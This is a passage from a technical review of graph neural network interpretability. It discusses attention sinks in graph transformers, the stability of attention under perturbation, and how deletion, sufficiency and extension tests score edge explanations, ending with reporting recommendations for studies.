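Similar accuracy with and without attention suggests that learned weights may add little. On Arxiv, Brody and colleagues report 71.7% for GCN, which has no attention, compared with 71.5% for GAT and 71.9% for GATv2, both with eight heads. This is weak evidence, though, because a trained network can rely on a component that it could have been trained without. The Particle Transformer performed almost as well when trained without its interaction term, but it failed badly when the term was removed after training.

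Fountoulakis and colleagues found a second way for attention to succeed on these random graphs. A mechanism can put almost all of each node's weight on its self-loop and so ignore the graph. If $\mu$ is large enough, both this mechanism and the one that favours neighbours of the same class classify every node correctly. A picture of the attention weights would show only loops for the first mechanism and thick lines throughout each class for the other, although their predictions are identical. By the reasoning of Jain and Wallace's second experiment, this would be evidence against attention as an explanation. Yet each picture describes its own network accurately, because only one of the networks uses neighbours.

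### Attention sinks in graph transformers

In many language models, the first token is an attention sink, meaning that it receives a large share of the attention even though it is often only a marker with no meaning. Bismuth cites a finding that nearly 80% of the attention heads in Llama 3.1 405B have a sink at that marker. Attending to the sink adds almost nothing to a token's state, which may help deep models by slowing the mixing of information between tokens.

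Graphs have no first node, so Bismuth asked whether graph transformers form sinks. The main tests used ZINC, a set of molecules with about 23 atoms each, for which the networks predict a chemical property. A node counts as a sink in one head if nodes give it more than 0.3 of their attention on average, about seven times an equal share. To calculate the sink rate, Bismuth took the node in each test molecule that was a sink in the most heads, then averaged the share of those heads over the molecules. The rate is for the layer where sinks are most common.

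GraphGPS had a sink rate of 0.42. GRIT, a graph transformer that uses attention alone to pass information between atoms, had a rate of 0.09. Small language models had rates of at least 0.95 on texts of the same length.

Bismuth proved three limits on $s_j$, the average attention that node $j$ can receive:

$$s_j \le \min\left\{\frac{1}{|O(j)|},\ \ \lambda_r + (1-\lambda_r)\frac{|B(j,r)|}{n},\ \ \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+n-1}\right\}$$

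The first limit comes from symmetry. The set $O(j)$ contains the nodes that the network cannot tell apart from $j$, so each atom in a ring of eight identical atoms gets exactly an eighth. The second comes from distance, where $\lambda_r$ is the largest share of attention that any node gives to nodes more than $r$ steps away, and $B(j,r)$ is the set of nodes within $r$ steps of $j$. The third comes from the raw scores, where $\Delta$ is the largest gap between the highest and lowest score at any receiver. With 23 atoms, a sink needs a gap of at least 2.24.

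On real molecules, the first two limits ruled out a sink in at most 5.1% of heads. GRIT's scores could also spread far enough to pass the third, so none of the limits explains why GRIT has so few sinks.

The main cause was the scoring rule. Most graph transformers use the dot product of query and key, which can keep growing as the sender's state gets larger. GRIT combines the query and key with information about the pair of atoms and then clips the result, so a larger state has little effect on the score. When Bismuth replaced only this rule with a dot product and retrained GRIT, the sink rate rose to 0.68.

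In a further test, doubling the size of one node's state turned that node into a sink in up to 39% of heads in the dot-product version, but in at most 0.2% of heads in the original GRIT. A node in a dot-product network can therefore receive a lot of attention just because its state contains large numbers.

The new rule also made GRIT's predictions much worse, and that loss of accuracy might by itself have caused the sinks. To check, Bismuth trained two versions without any information about bonds or distances. They were equally inaccurate, but the sink rate was 0.21 with GRIT's rule and 0.53 with the dot-product rule.

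### Does the most-attended atom matter?

Bismuth then removed all attention to the most-attended atom in every layer and measured the prediction error. The ablation ratio is this error divided by the error after removing all attention to a random atom instead. A ratio of 1 means the most-attended atom mattered no more than a random one. In a second version of the test, Bismuth scaled up the remaining weights so that they again summed to one.

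| Network | Sink rate | Error before removal | Ablation ratio | Ratio with weights rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT | 0.09 | 0.064 | 2.06 ± 0.79 | 1.35 ± 0.62 |
| GRIT with dot product | 0.68 | 0.373 | 1.22 ± 0.43 | 1.23 ± 0.46 |
| GraphGPS | 0.42 | 0.072 | 1.01 ± 0.02 | 1.00 ± 0.01 |
| GraphGPS without message passing | 0.51 | 0.200 | 1.11 ± 0.09 | 2.03 ± 2.08 |
| GRIT without graph information | 0.21 | 0.542 | 1.17 ± 0.07 | 1.25 ± 0.17 |
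| The same with dot product | 0.53 | 0.543 | 1.15 ± 0.12 | 1.14 ± 0.11 |

A drawing that marks the most-attended atom in each molecule doesn't show whether that atom matters, because it would look equally convincing for GRIT and GraphGPS. In GRIT, cutting off the marked atom led to about twice the error of cutting off a random one. In GraphGPS, it made no difference which atom was cut off, although the marked atom received far more attention.

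The evidence is stronger for GraphGPS than for GRIT. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals from three training runs, or five for GraphGPS. With the weights rescaled, GRIT's interval runs from 0.73 to 1.97, so that test does not establish whether its most-attended atom matters more than a random one. Part of the original effect may have come from the reduction in total input.

The ratio also doesn't measure how much attention matters overall in GraphGPS. GraphGPS also passes messages along the bonds, and its predictions may depend mostly on those messages. Cutting off any atom's attention might then have little effect, and the ratio would be close to 1 whichever atom was chosen. Without message passing the ratio was 1.11, but the rescaled version varied too much between runs to support a conclusion.

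The scoring rule also does not fully explain which networks rely on their most-attended atom. The two versions without graph information had very different sink rates but almost the same ablation ratio. Bismuth tested only one network with a clipped score, on molecules, so other designs may behave differently.

### Reference nodes and massive activations

These results make it more plausible that El and colleagues' reference nodes are sinks, because their transformers compute attention with dot products, the rule that produced sinks in Bismuth's experiments. But those transformers have one or two layers instead of ten, and they classify nodes in graphs of up to several thousand nodes instead of predicting a property of a small molecule.

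A node can also produce a vertical line in a thresholded heatmap without being a sink. On Cora, a node would need raw scores about 7.1 above the lowest to reach an average attention of 0.3, but a line appears as soon as the node's weights pass the heatmap's threshold. A simple first check would be to measure the value vectors of the reference nodes. If these were close to zero, the other nodes could hardly be comparing themselves with the reference nodes. If they were large, both explanations would remain possible until someone removed the reference nodes and measured the effect.

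Massive activations are a related warning sign. These are a few numbers in a token's state that are far larger than the rest, and language models with sinks often have them. In 2024, Bini, Sorbi and Marchand-Maillet reported massive activations in GNNs with attention, and Bismuth cites their paper as earlier evidence of sink-like behaviour on graphs.

However, an unusually large node state does not always come with a sink. Over the layers of GRIT, the squared length of the largest node state grew from 2.4 to 4.8 times the square of the average length, yet sinks stayed rare because the scoring rule barely responds to length. An unusually large state is therefore a reason to check for a sink, particularly in a dot-product network, but not proof that there is one.

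### Instability under small changes to the graph

If adding a few edges completely rearranges the attention weights, a reader may doubt that the original weights meant much. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks*, tested this by attaching new neighbours to a few randomly chosen nodes. In GAT, this changed the order of the most heavily weighted neighbours and many of the predictions.

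Their remedy, FGAI, trains a replacement for the attention weights with four aims:

- the most heavily weighted neighbours should mostly be the same as in the original network;
- they should stay the same when small disturbances change the weights;
- the predictions should be close to the original ones;
- the predictions should also withstand disturbances.

The third aim is necessary because weights can change greatly while their ranking stays the same. Hu and colleagues give the example of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 becoming 0.9, 0.051 and 0.049. During training, FGAI searches for the most damaging disturbance and then adjusts the weights to withstand it.

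On Amazon-Photo, a network of products that customers often buy together, the accuracy in percent was as follows.

| Network | Original graph | After adding nodes | FGAI, original graph | FGAI, after adding nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 82 | 24 | 87 | 86 |
| GATv2 | 80 | 37 | 82 | 83 |
| Graph transformer | 85 | 81 | 88 | 87 |

FGAI, which Hu and colleagues published in a journal in 2025, also reduced the average change in GAT's attention weights to about a fifth of its former size.

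This is strong evidence that FGAI makes the predictions more robust, but weaker evidence about whether the weights were faithful. When GAT's accuracy falls from 82% to 24%, its computation has changed a great deal, so faithful weights should change too, and stable ones would be misleading. Stable weights can also be uninformative, since a network that always divided its attention equally would keep the same ranking whatever happened. Hu and colleagues saw something close to this with layer normalisation, which made GAT's attention almost as stable as FGAI did but cut its accuracy on the original graph to 44%.

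The first aim also assumes that the original weights highlighted the right neighbours, which is part of the dispute. If they highlighted the wrong ones, FGAI is trained to highlight those too. Its weights might still be faithful to the new network, which uses them, but they would not explain the old one any better.

Hu and colleagues tested the link between weights and predictions more directly by ranking all the edges in the graph by attention weight and deleting up to half of them, starting from either the heaviest or the lightest. On the original graphs, deleting the heaviest edges first harmed predictions more in every network. This supports using attention weights to judge which edges matter, but the bias from degree could produce the same result. Deleting the heaviest edges first leaves many sparsely connected nodes with no neighbours, while deleting the lightest first mostly removes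 some of the neighbours of well-connected nodes. Repeating the test with equal weights would show how much of the difference comes from what the network learned.

After the attack, deleting the edges with the smallest weights improved the predictions of GAT and GATv2. Hu and colleagues call this a complete loss of interpretability. The improvement may have occurred because the attack had added some of the deleted edges. If so, edges with small weights were causing errors, and a drawing that left them out would have hidden the cause.

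### Training for concentrated attention

Another approach is to train the network so that its attention is easier to use as an explanation. In *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar (2025) tried this with simulated teams of three to five robots. Each robot is a node that can send messages to every other robot, and a single GATv2 layer sets the weight of each message. The teams had to reach assigned goals, pass through a narrow gap in a wall, or find a hidden landmark.

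Kailas and colleagues added a penalty on the entropy of the attention weights,

$$H(\alpha) = -\sum_i \alpha_i \log \alpha_i$$

which is largest when all weights are equal. Four weights of 0.25 have an entropy of 1.39, while weights of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.59. The penalty therefore pushes each robot to concentrate on a few messages.

They then used the attention weights as an edge mask and compared them with the masks from GNNExplainer and GraphMask. One measure, delta fidelity, is the change in the output after removing the explanation minus the change after keeping only the explanation, so higher is better. GNNExplainer did best on this measure without the penalty, but attention did best once the penalty was added. Attention also became the most faithful of the three on a second measure, which compares the robots' original decisions with those they make when only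 the explanation is kept.

Task performance changed little overall, but there were large changes in the gap task with four robots. The success rate rose from 69% to 100%, while the share of runs without a collision between robots fell from 58% to 32%.

Some of the improvement in delta fidelity follows from the way the mask works. Suppose four robots send identical messages, the mask multiplies each message, and the output is proportional to the total. With equal weights, the mask keeps a quarter of each message and leaves three quarters in the remainder. Removing the explanation then changes the output by 25% and keeping only the explanation changes it by 75%, so delta fidelity is −0.5. With the concentrated weights above, the changes are 73% and 27%, so delta fidelity is 0.46. The attention weights describe both networks equally well, but the second network scores much higher.

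The theoretical argument for the penalty is also incomplete. Kailas and colleagues measure the distance between an explanation and the part of the graph it leaves out as $\sum |2\alpha_{ij} - 1|$, and argue that lower entropy increases it. But this distance doesn't change until a weight exceeds one half. Four robots with weights of 0.25 each give the same distance as four with weights of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, although the second set has half the entropy.

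Still, a robot that puts nearly all its weight on one message receives little from the others, unless their messages are very large. Training with the penalty can produce a network for which attention is a good explanation, even if the same attention weights would have been misleading for the network trained without it.

The benefit may depend on the design. Bismuth added a similar penalty to GRIT at two strengths. The prediction error rose from 0.064 without the penalty to 0.082 and 0.089, while the ablation ratio fell from 2.06 to 1.83 and 1.71. The intervals overlap, so the penalty may not have changed how much the most-attended atom mattered, but there is no sign that it made that atom more important.

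## How can an edge score be tested, and what do the tests leave undecided?

Patel and Ganguly tested the highlighted splittings in jets by removing them and by keeping only them. The first test measures deletion fidelity, the change in the output after removing the highest-scoring edges. The second measures sufficiency, and an explanation is sufficient if keeping only those edges hardly changes the output. Neither test requires knowing the correct edges in advance, so both work on real data. But the results depend on what counts as removing an edge, and on how the network behaves on a graph that has lost many of its edges.

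### Deleting the top edges and keeping only the top edges

Suppose five edges add 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 to the score of the predicted class, for a total of 10. A method that highlights the first two does well on both tests, because deleting them lowers the score by 8 and keeping only those two lowers it by 2. A method that highlights the last two does badly, with drops of 1 and 9.

One test would be enough here because the two changes always add up to 10. One test is not enough when edges can replace each other or work only in combination. Suppose a molecule has two nitro groups, and a network predicts that a molecule causes mutations if it has at least one. If a picture highlights one group, keeping only that group preserves the prediction, but deleting it changes nothing because the other group is still there. If the network predicts mutations only when both groups are present, deleting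 the highlighted group reverses the prediction, but keeping only that group also reverses it.

Both tests also require choosing how many edges to remove. Di Mauro and colleagues delete the top 10% of the edges, then 20%, and so on up to 50%. They plot the change in the output at each step and use the area under the curve as the score, so a ranking scores better if it places influential edges early.

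### Structural deletion and message suppression

Structural deletion removes an edge from the graph and recomputes everything that depends on the graph, including the coefficients of the other edges. Message suppression sets the message on the edge to zero and leaves every other coefficient unchanged.

Suppose a node averages messages of 9, 3 and 6 from three neighbours, which gives 6, and we remove the first two. Structural deletion raises the remaining neighbour's coefficient from 1/3 to 1, so the node still receives 6 and the two edges appear not to matter. Message suppression keeps the coefficient at 1/3, so the node receives 2.

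Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two operations give the same output if, in every round, adding a message of zero does not change the combined message and removing an edge does not change the coefficients of the remaining edges. The proof goes round by round. If every node has the same state under both operations, the remaining messages and their coefficients are the same, so the next states are too.

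GIN meets both conditions because it adds messages with a coefficient of 1. GCN fails the second condition because its coefficients depend on how many edges each node has. In the four-paper graph from the first section, deleting the citation between A and B raises the coefficient from C to A from 0.41 to 0.5. GATv2 also fails the second condition, because of the softmax. In the same example, deleting the edge from B to A raises A's attention weight on itself from 0.24 to 0.73 and its weight on C from 0.09 to 0.27. A network that takes a plain mean fails the first condition because a zero still counts in the denominator.

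When a network adds up its weighted messages, the difference between the two operations at node $v$ in the first round is

$$\Delta_v = \sum_{(u,v) \in E \setminus U} \big[c_{uv}(E \setminus U) - c_{uv}(E)\big]\,\psi(x_u, x_v)$$

where $E$ is the set of edges, $U$ is the set of removed edges, and $\psi(x_u, x_v)$ is the message from $u$. In the example this is (1 − 1/3) × 6 = 4, the gap between 6 and 2. The removed edges don't appear in the sum at all. The whole difference comes from edges that nobody meant to test.

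The right operation depends on the question. Structural deletion suits questions about the data, such as whether the network would have classified a paper differently if it had not cited another, while message suppression suits questions about the computation, such as whether the network used the message passed along that citation. Bismuth's two ablations of the most-attended atom, with and without rescaling the other weights, differed similarly.

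### Does the kind of removal change which ranking wins?

A method that scores edges usually perturbs the network, as a test does, so the choice between the two operations arises both in building the ranking and in testing it. Di Mauro and colleagues tried every combination of the two choices. They built rankings with Integrated Gradients, which puts a gate on every edge, opens all the gates gradually from 0 to 1, and adds up each gate's effect on the output as they open. The gate acts before the network computes its degrees or attention weights in the structural ranking, and multiplies the finished message in the message ranking.

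Let $F_{SM}$ be the deletion area of the structural ranking when the test suppresses messages, and so on for the other three combinations. Two differences then compare the rankings under the same test:

$$C_S = F_{SS} - F_{MS}, \qquad C_M = F_{MM} - F_{SM}, \qquad D = C_S + C_M$$

If both $C_S$ and $C_M$ are positive, each ranking outperforms the other under the kind of removal that produced it. If $D$ differs from zero, the advantage of one ranking over the other depends on the test.

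The experiments covered nine datasets for classifying whole graphs, four synthetic and five real. For each combination of dataset and network design, the researchers trained 40 networks, with ten random starts at each depth from two to five rounds. On all nine datasets, the two tests agreed for GIN to within 0.00001 on the raw score of the predicted class, as the proof requires. After excluding one dataset on which the networks had learned almost nothing, the researchers had eight combinations with GCN and three with GATv2 left. The table shows six of these eleven.

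| Dataset and network | $C_S$ | $C_M$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.49 | 1.63 | 3.12 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.89 | 0.22 | 1.11 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.11 | 1.24 | 1.13 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.55 | 0.29 | −0.26 |
| BACE, GATv2 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mutagenicity, GATv2 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

In ten of the eleven combinations, $D$ was positive for all ten random starts. In nine of those ten, each ranking did better than the other under its own kind of removal. In the tenth, Synth-Dist, the message ranking did better in both tests. On BA-2Motifs, the average $D$ was too uncertain to determine its sign. The average also obscured a drop in $D$ from 0.43 in networks with two rounds to −0.92 in networks with four.

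Published comparisons of explanation methods are therefore hard to interpret unless they state the kind of removal. A method that masks messages has an advantage if the test suppresses messages, but not if it deletes edges from the graph. Changing the kind of removal can thus reverse the ranking of two methods without either getting better at finding what the network used. However, a consistent difference can still be small, and these results cover only graph classification. All three GATv2 combinations use molecular data.

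The sign of $D$ also depended on which model output was measured. On BA-2Motifs, it was slightly negative for the raw class score but clearly positive for the predicted probability. A GNN also treats an undirected edge as two directed edges, so removing one still lets messages pass in the other direction. When the researchers scored and removed both directions together, each ranking performed best under its own kind of removal in all eleven combinations.

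The results for GNNExplainer were less regular. The same ranking had a different deletion area under the two tests in seven of the eleven combinations. But when the researchers built a mask each way, each mask outperformed the other on its own test in only four combinations. Repeated runs on the same graph often produced quite different rankings, even with up to 1,600 optimisation steps, so part of the irregularity probably comes from GNNExplainer itself.

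### Graphs unlike the training data

Shin and colleagues avoided deleting edges when they tested GAtt, because the resulting graph may be unlike any in the training data. A large change in the output could then come from that mismatch rather than from the importance of the deleted edges. Suppressing messages doesn't avoid the problem, because it can produce internal states that never occur in normal operation.

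Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) showed in *GInX-Eval* how badly this can distort a sufficiency test. They included a deliberately wrong explanation, Inverse, which gives the highest scores to the edges the benchmark marks as irrelevant. Inverse did better on the test than every real method on a dataset of handwritten digits turned into graphs, and a random ranking did best on BA-2Motifs.

Their remedy is to let the network adapt. GInX-Eval removes the top share $t$ of the edges from every graph in the training and test sets, trains the network further on the reduced graphs, and then measures

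$$\mathrm{GInX}(t) = 1 - \mathrm{TestAcc}(t)$$

where TestAcc is the accuracy on the reduced test graphs. On a synthetic task where the network has to tell houses from grids, removing the irrelevant edges lowered the accuracy of the original network. After further training it no longer did, while removing the marked edges still caused a sharp drop.

By this measure, several gradient-based methods removed less useful information than a random choice of edges, which contradicts earlier comparisons. However, on every dataset except one, random removal did about as much damage as removing the marked edges. Amara and colleagues explain that a random selection includes some marked edges and others correlated with them. On those datasets, a method's failure to beat random removal is therefore weak evidence against it.

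Retraining also changes what the test measures. Suppose a network recognises mutagenic molecules by their nitro groups, and these molecules usually also contain a particular carbon ring. If we remove the nitro groups and train further, the network can learn to use the ring and stay just as accurate. GInX-Eval would then score the nitro groups as uninformative, although the original network relied on them. So the method measures whether the data still contain enough information without the highlighted edges, not how the original network used those edges.

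Robust fidelity keeps the original network and damages the graph less. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) proposes practical substitutes for a measure based on information theory that can't be computed without knowing the statistics of the graphs. The substitutes delete edges at random over many trials instead of all at once. If an explanation has 6 of a graph's 30 edges, the ordinary sufficiency test leaves only those 6. Deleting each of the other edges with a probability of 0.3 leaves about 23, so the graph looks much more like the originals. The same group later proposed F-Fidelity, and Di Mauro and colleagues describe the pair as randomising or fine-tuning the evaluation. Neither proposal settles whether to delete edges or suppress messages.

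### Measures that disagree

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, prove that for some networks and graphs, changing the permitted perturbations can move an explanation's score from one end of the scale to the other. In their experiments, the ranking of three networks also changed with the perturbation. When the test replaced the unselected part of the graph with part of a different graph, one network's explanations scored 81 and another's scored 78. When the test deleted random edges instead, the first network's explanations scored 82 and the second's scored 84. These differences are about as large as the variation between training runs, so the proof supports the claim better than the experiments do.

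They also found that deletion tests can fail to penalize an explanation for including irrelevant edges. If only one edge matters, deleting all of a two-edge explanation that contains it has the same effect as deleting all of a ten-edge explanation that contains it, so both score equally well. The random version of robust fidelity has the same defect, because its chance of removing the important edge doesn't depend on how many other edges the explanation contains. Deleting exactly one edge at random does separate the two explanations, because it removes the important edge half the time in the shorter one and a tenth of the time in the longer one.

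Azzolin and colleagues confirmed this on a synthetic dataset by enlarging the explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%. The robust score rose from 18 to 21, while the score with a fixed number of deletions fell from 54 to 34.

An explanation can score perfectly on faithfulness and still be useless. Some GNNs are injective, which means that different inputs always lead to different states. In such a network, changing any edge within reach of the target alters the output at least slightly. If the output must stay the same under every possible change to the rest of the graph, the explanation has to include every edge within reach, and for a prediction about a whole graph, it has to be the whole graph. That explanation would be the same whatever the network had learned, so a useful one has to give up some faithfulness in this strict sense.

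### When the network ignores the marked edges

Comparing an explanation with marked edges leaves the graph intact, but it assumes that the network used those edges. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer challenged this assumption in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises three of their objections.

One objection is that the network may not need the marked evidence. If every graph contains either motif A or motif B, a network can detect only B and use a constant in the classifier to predict A by default when B is absent. A faithful method will then never highlight motif A, and the benchmark will count that as a failure. Another objection is that a trivial rule, such as highlighting the target's nearest neighbours, can match the marked edges without examining the network. The third is that a poorly trained network may not have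 learned the intended rule, in which case the benchmark counts the network's mistakes against the explanation method.

A synthetic task from Di Mauro and colleagues shows how the last problem could arise. Each graph in Synth-Dist contains two houses, and the class depends on the distance between them. The marked edges are those of both houses and the shortest path between them. GINs with two rounds reached 62% accuracy, while those with five reached 100%. A message can't cross a long path in two rounds, so the shallow networks could not have used the marked structure as intended. A good explanation of those networks should therefore not match the marked edges.

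The marked edges can also include more than the task requires. In the BA-Shapes benchmark, each house is a square with a triangle on top. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the square or the triangle alone predicts the class of several node types nearly as well as the whole house. A network that relies only on triangles would therefore be accurate. A method that highlighted only triangles would explain that network correctly but score lower for omitting the other marked edges. The paper proposes searching for the smallest motif that predicts a given network's output and marking that motif instead.

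*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) found that deletion and sufficiency scores ranked explanation methods in a similar order to scores against marked edges on three datasets, including BA-Shapes. But Amara and colleagues found that the marked edges themselves got a sufficiency score of only about 0.5, where 1 is perfect, on all but one of the datasets that had them. Agreement on a few benchmarks therefore doesn't justify substituting one kind of score for the other elsewhere. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanation methods, likewise concludes that no single faithfulness measure suits every dataset, and uses two.

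### Networks that choose their own edges

Some networks produce an explanation as part of their ordinary operation. An extractor scores each edge or node, and a classifier predicts the class from what the extractor selected. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, tested several of these networks and found limitations both in the networks and in the measures of faithfulness, even though the selected edges would seem to be the reason for the answer when the classifier receives only those edges.

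The weak point is that the extractor reads the whole graph. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with graphs of red and blue nodes, where the class depends on which colour is more common. Every graph also has one green and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the class. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes itself, then select the green node if there are at least as many red nodes as blue, and the violet node otherwise. The classifier then needs only the selected node's colour. The network classifies every graph correctly, but its explanation never includes the red and blue nodes that determine the class.

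They prove that this arrangement can achieve the lowest possible loss for five published designs, so minimizing the loss does not rule it out. To see whether real networks could learn it, they trained three designs to highlight irrelevant parts of the graph, such as background pixels in images of digits or punctuation in sentences. This worked in nearly every case. On the digits, for example, the accuracy of one design, GSAT, fell from 94.7% to 93.8% while it highlighted the background.

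The explanations from these networks are known to be wrong, which gives a rare chance to check the tests themselves. The table shows the percentage of explanations that each test rejected for one design, SMGNN. A sufficiency test rejects an explanation if the prediction changes on any of up to 50 altered graphs, and the deletion test rejects it if the prediction stays the same on any of them.

| Dataset | Sufficiency | Deletion fidelity | Robust sufficiency | EST |
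|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | 12 | 20 | 0 | 48 |
| Digit images | 88 | 58 | 99 | 100 |
| MUTAG molecules | 59 | 5 | 72 | 96 |
| Sentences | 8 | 44 | 4 | 54 |

Robust sufficiency fails on the coloured graphs because it deletes only edges, and the class depends only on the number of nodes of each colour. The ordinary sufficiency test also misses many cases. If only the green node is left, the graph has no red or blue nodes, so red is "at least as common" as blue and the prediction stays the same.

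The last column is the measure that Azzolin and colleagues propose, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST). It keeps the explanation $R$, adds back different parts of the original graph $G$, and records the largest change $d$ in the prediction $f$:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

For instance, adding back the violet node and a few blue nodes would reverse a prediction that the green node supposedly explains. EST still missed about half of the false explanations on two of the datasets, though it caught more with more trials. Damaged graphs are also still a problem, because EST can reject a faithful explanation if one of the partial graphs is unlike those the network was trained on.

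Networks can learn the same pattern without being deliberately trained to. SMGNN, trained normally on the digits, highlighted background pixels while classifying 87% of the images correctly, and EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations. GSAT highlighted the digits, and EST rejected only 2.4% of its explanations. The researchers had tuned the networks towards small explanations, which may have made the pattern more common than in ordinary use. On the sentences, GSAT highlighted every word and EST rejected none of its explanations, because EST can't detect an explanation that includes too much.

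### Minimal explanations

An extractor that correctly reports edges the network uses may still leave out most of what matters. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* that several popular training objectives favour the smallest part of the graph that still gives the right class. The proof assumes a perfectly accurate network whose extractor either keeps or drops each edge.

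Their example is a classifier that outputs yes if a graph has at least one edge. For a triangle, the smallest explanation is any single edge. Keeping only that edge preserves the output, so its sufficiency is perfect. Deleting it leaves two other edges and the output is still yes, so its necessity is zero. They define faithfulness as the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, which is zero whenever either is zero.

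A score of zero seems harsh for an edge that guarantees the answer, and it partly reflects the choice of the harmonic mean. A second classifier, which answers yes only if every node has an edge, raises a more worrying problem for anyone who reads the pictures. For any graph where both classifiers answer yes, their smallest explanations are the same single edges, so the picture can't show which rule the network follows. If a graph has two connected nodes and one isolated node, the second classifier answers no because of the isolated node, but any of the three nodes by itself is an equally small explanation.

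The problem disappears when the class depends only on whether a certain motif, such as a nitro group, is present. The smallest explanation is then the motif itself, and nothing else in the graph can change the class. Small built-in explanations are therefore reliable for motif tasks, provided the extractor isn't encoding the answer in its choice of subgraph. They are much less reliable for tasks that depend on counts, distances or the absence of something.

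### Feeding the explanation back in

If the selected edges contain everything the network needs, the network should select them again when it is run on those edges alone. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) study why this often fails. On BA-2Motifs, four designs (including GAT, with its attention used as the mask) gave some edges different scores on the second pass. The changes were mostly on edges the benchmark marks as unimportant.

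Message passing directly causes the scores to shift on the second pass. The extractor computes an edge's score from the states of its two nodes, which depend on messages from the surrounding edges, and the first mask weakens some of those messages. The researchers suggest that important edges stay stable because their scores depend on something other than the surrounding edges, whereas context determines the scores of many other edges. Consistent with this, even the important edges became unstable when the researchers penalised large explanations so strongly that accuracy fell from above 95% to 81%.

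They use the instability to correct the scores. If $m$ is an edge's first score and $\Delta s$ is the change on the second pass, the new score is

$$\tilde m = \max\big(0,\ (1 - \eta\,\Delta s)\,m\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\eta = 1$, an edge that goes from 0.8 to 0.3 ends up at 0.4, while one that goes from 0.7 to 0.68 ends up at 0.69 and overtakes it.

The corrected scores matched the marked edges better in all 16 combinations of design and dataset, by up to 3.9 percentage points of AUROC. Results for sufficiency were mixed, and for GAT on one set of molecules the average change in the output rose from 0.4% to 1.2%. The correction therefore makes the explanations more plausible but not reliably more faithful. An unstable score can still be true of the original run, because the classifier did multiply that edge by 0.8 in that run and the second pass uses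 a different graph.

### What a study should report

Di Mauro and colleagues recommend that every fidelity score come with the kind of removal, the output measured, the target class, and the unit removed. The other results add to that list. For a reader to be able to check a picture of edge scores, the study should:

- state which number the picture shows, for which rounds and heads, how it combines them, and what happens to self-loops and edges below the threshold;
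- say whether the test deletes edges or suppresses messages, and give both results unless the question clearly calls for one;
- name the output (raw class score, probability or changed prediction) and say whether the test removes one direction of an edge or both;
- report deletion and sufficiency separately, for several numbers of removed edges;
- run the same test on random edges, on the reversed ranking, and on the scores that equal weights would give;
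- repeat the training and the explanation method from several random starts and show the spread;
- give evidence that the network used the marked edges before counting a match with them as a success;
- for a network that selects its own edges, add back parts of the unselected graph and report how often the prediction changes.
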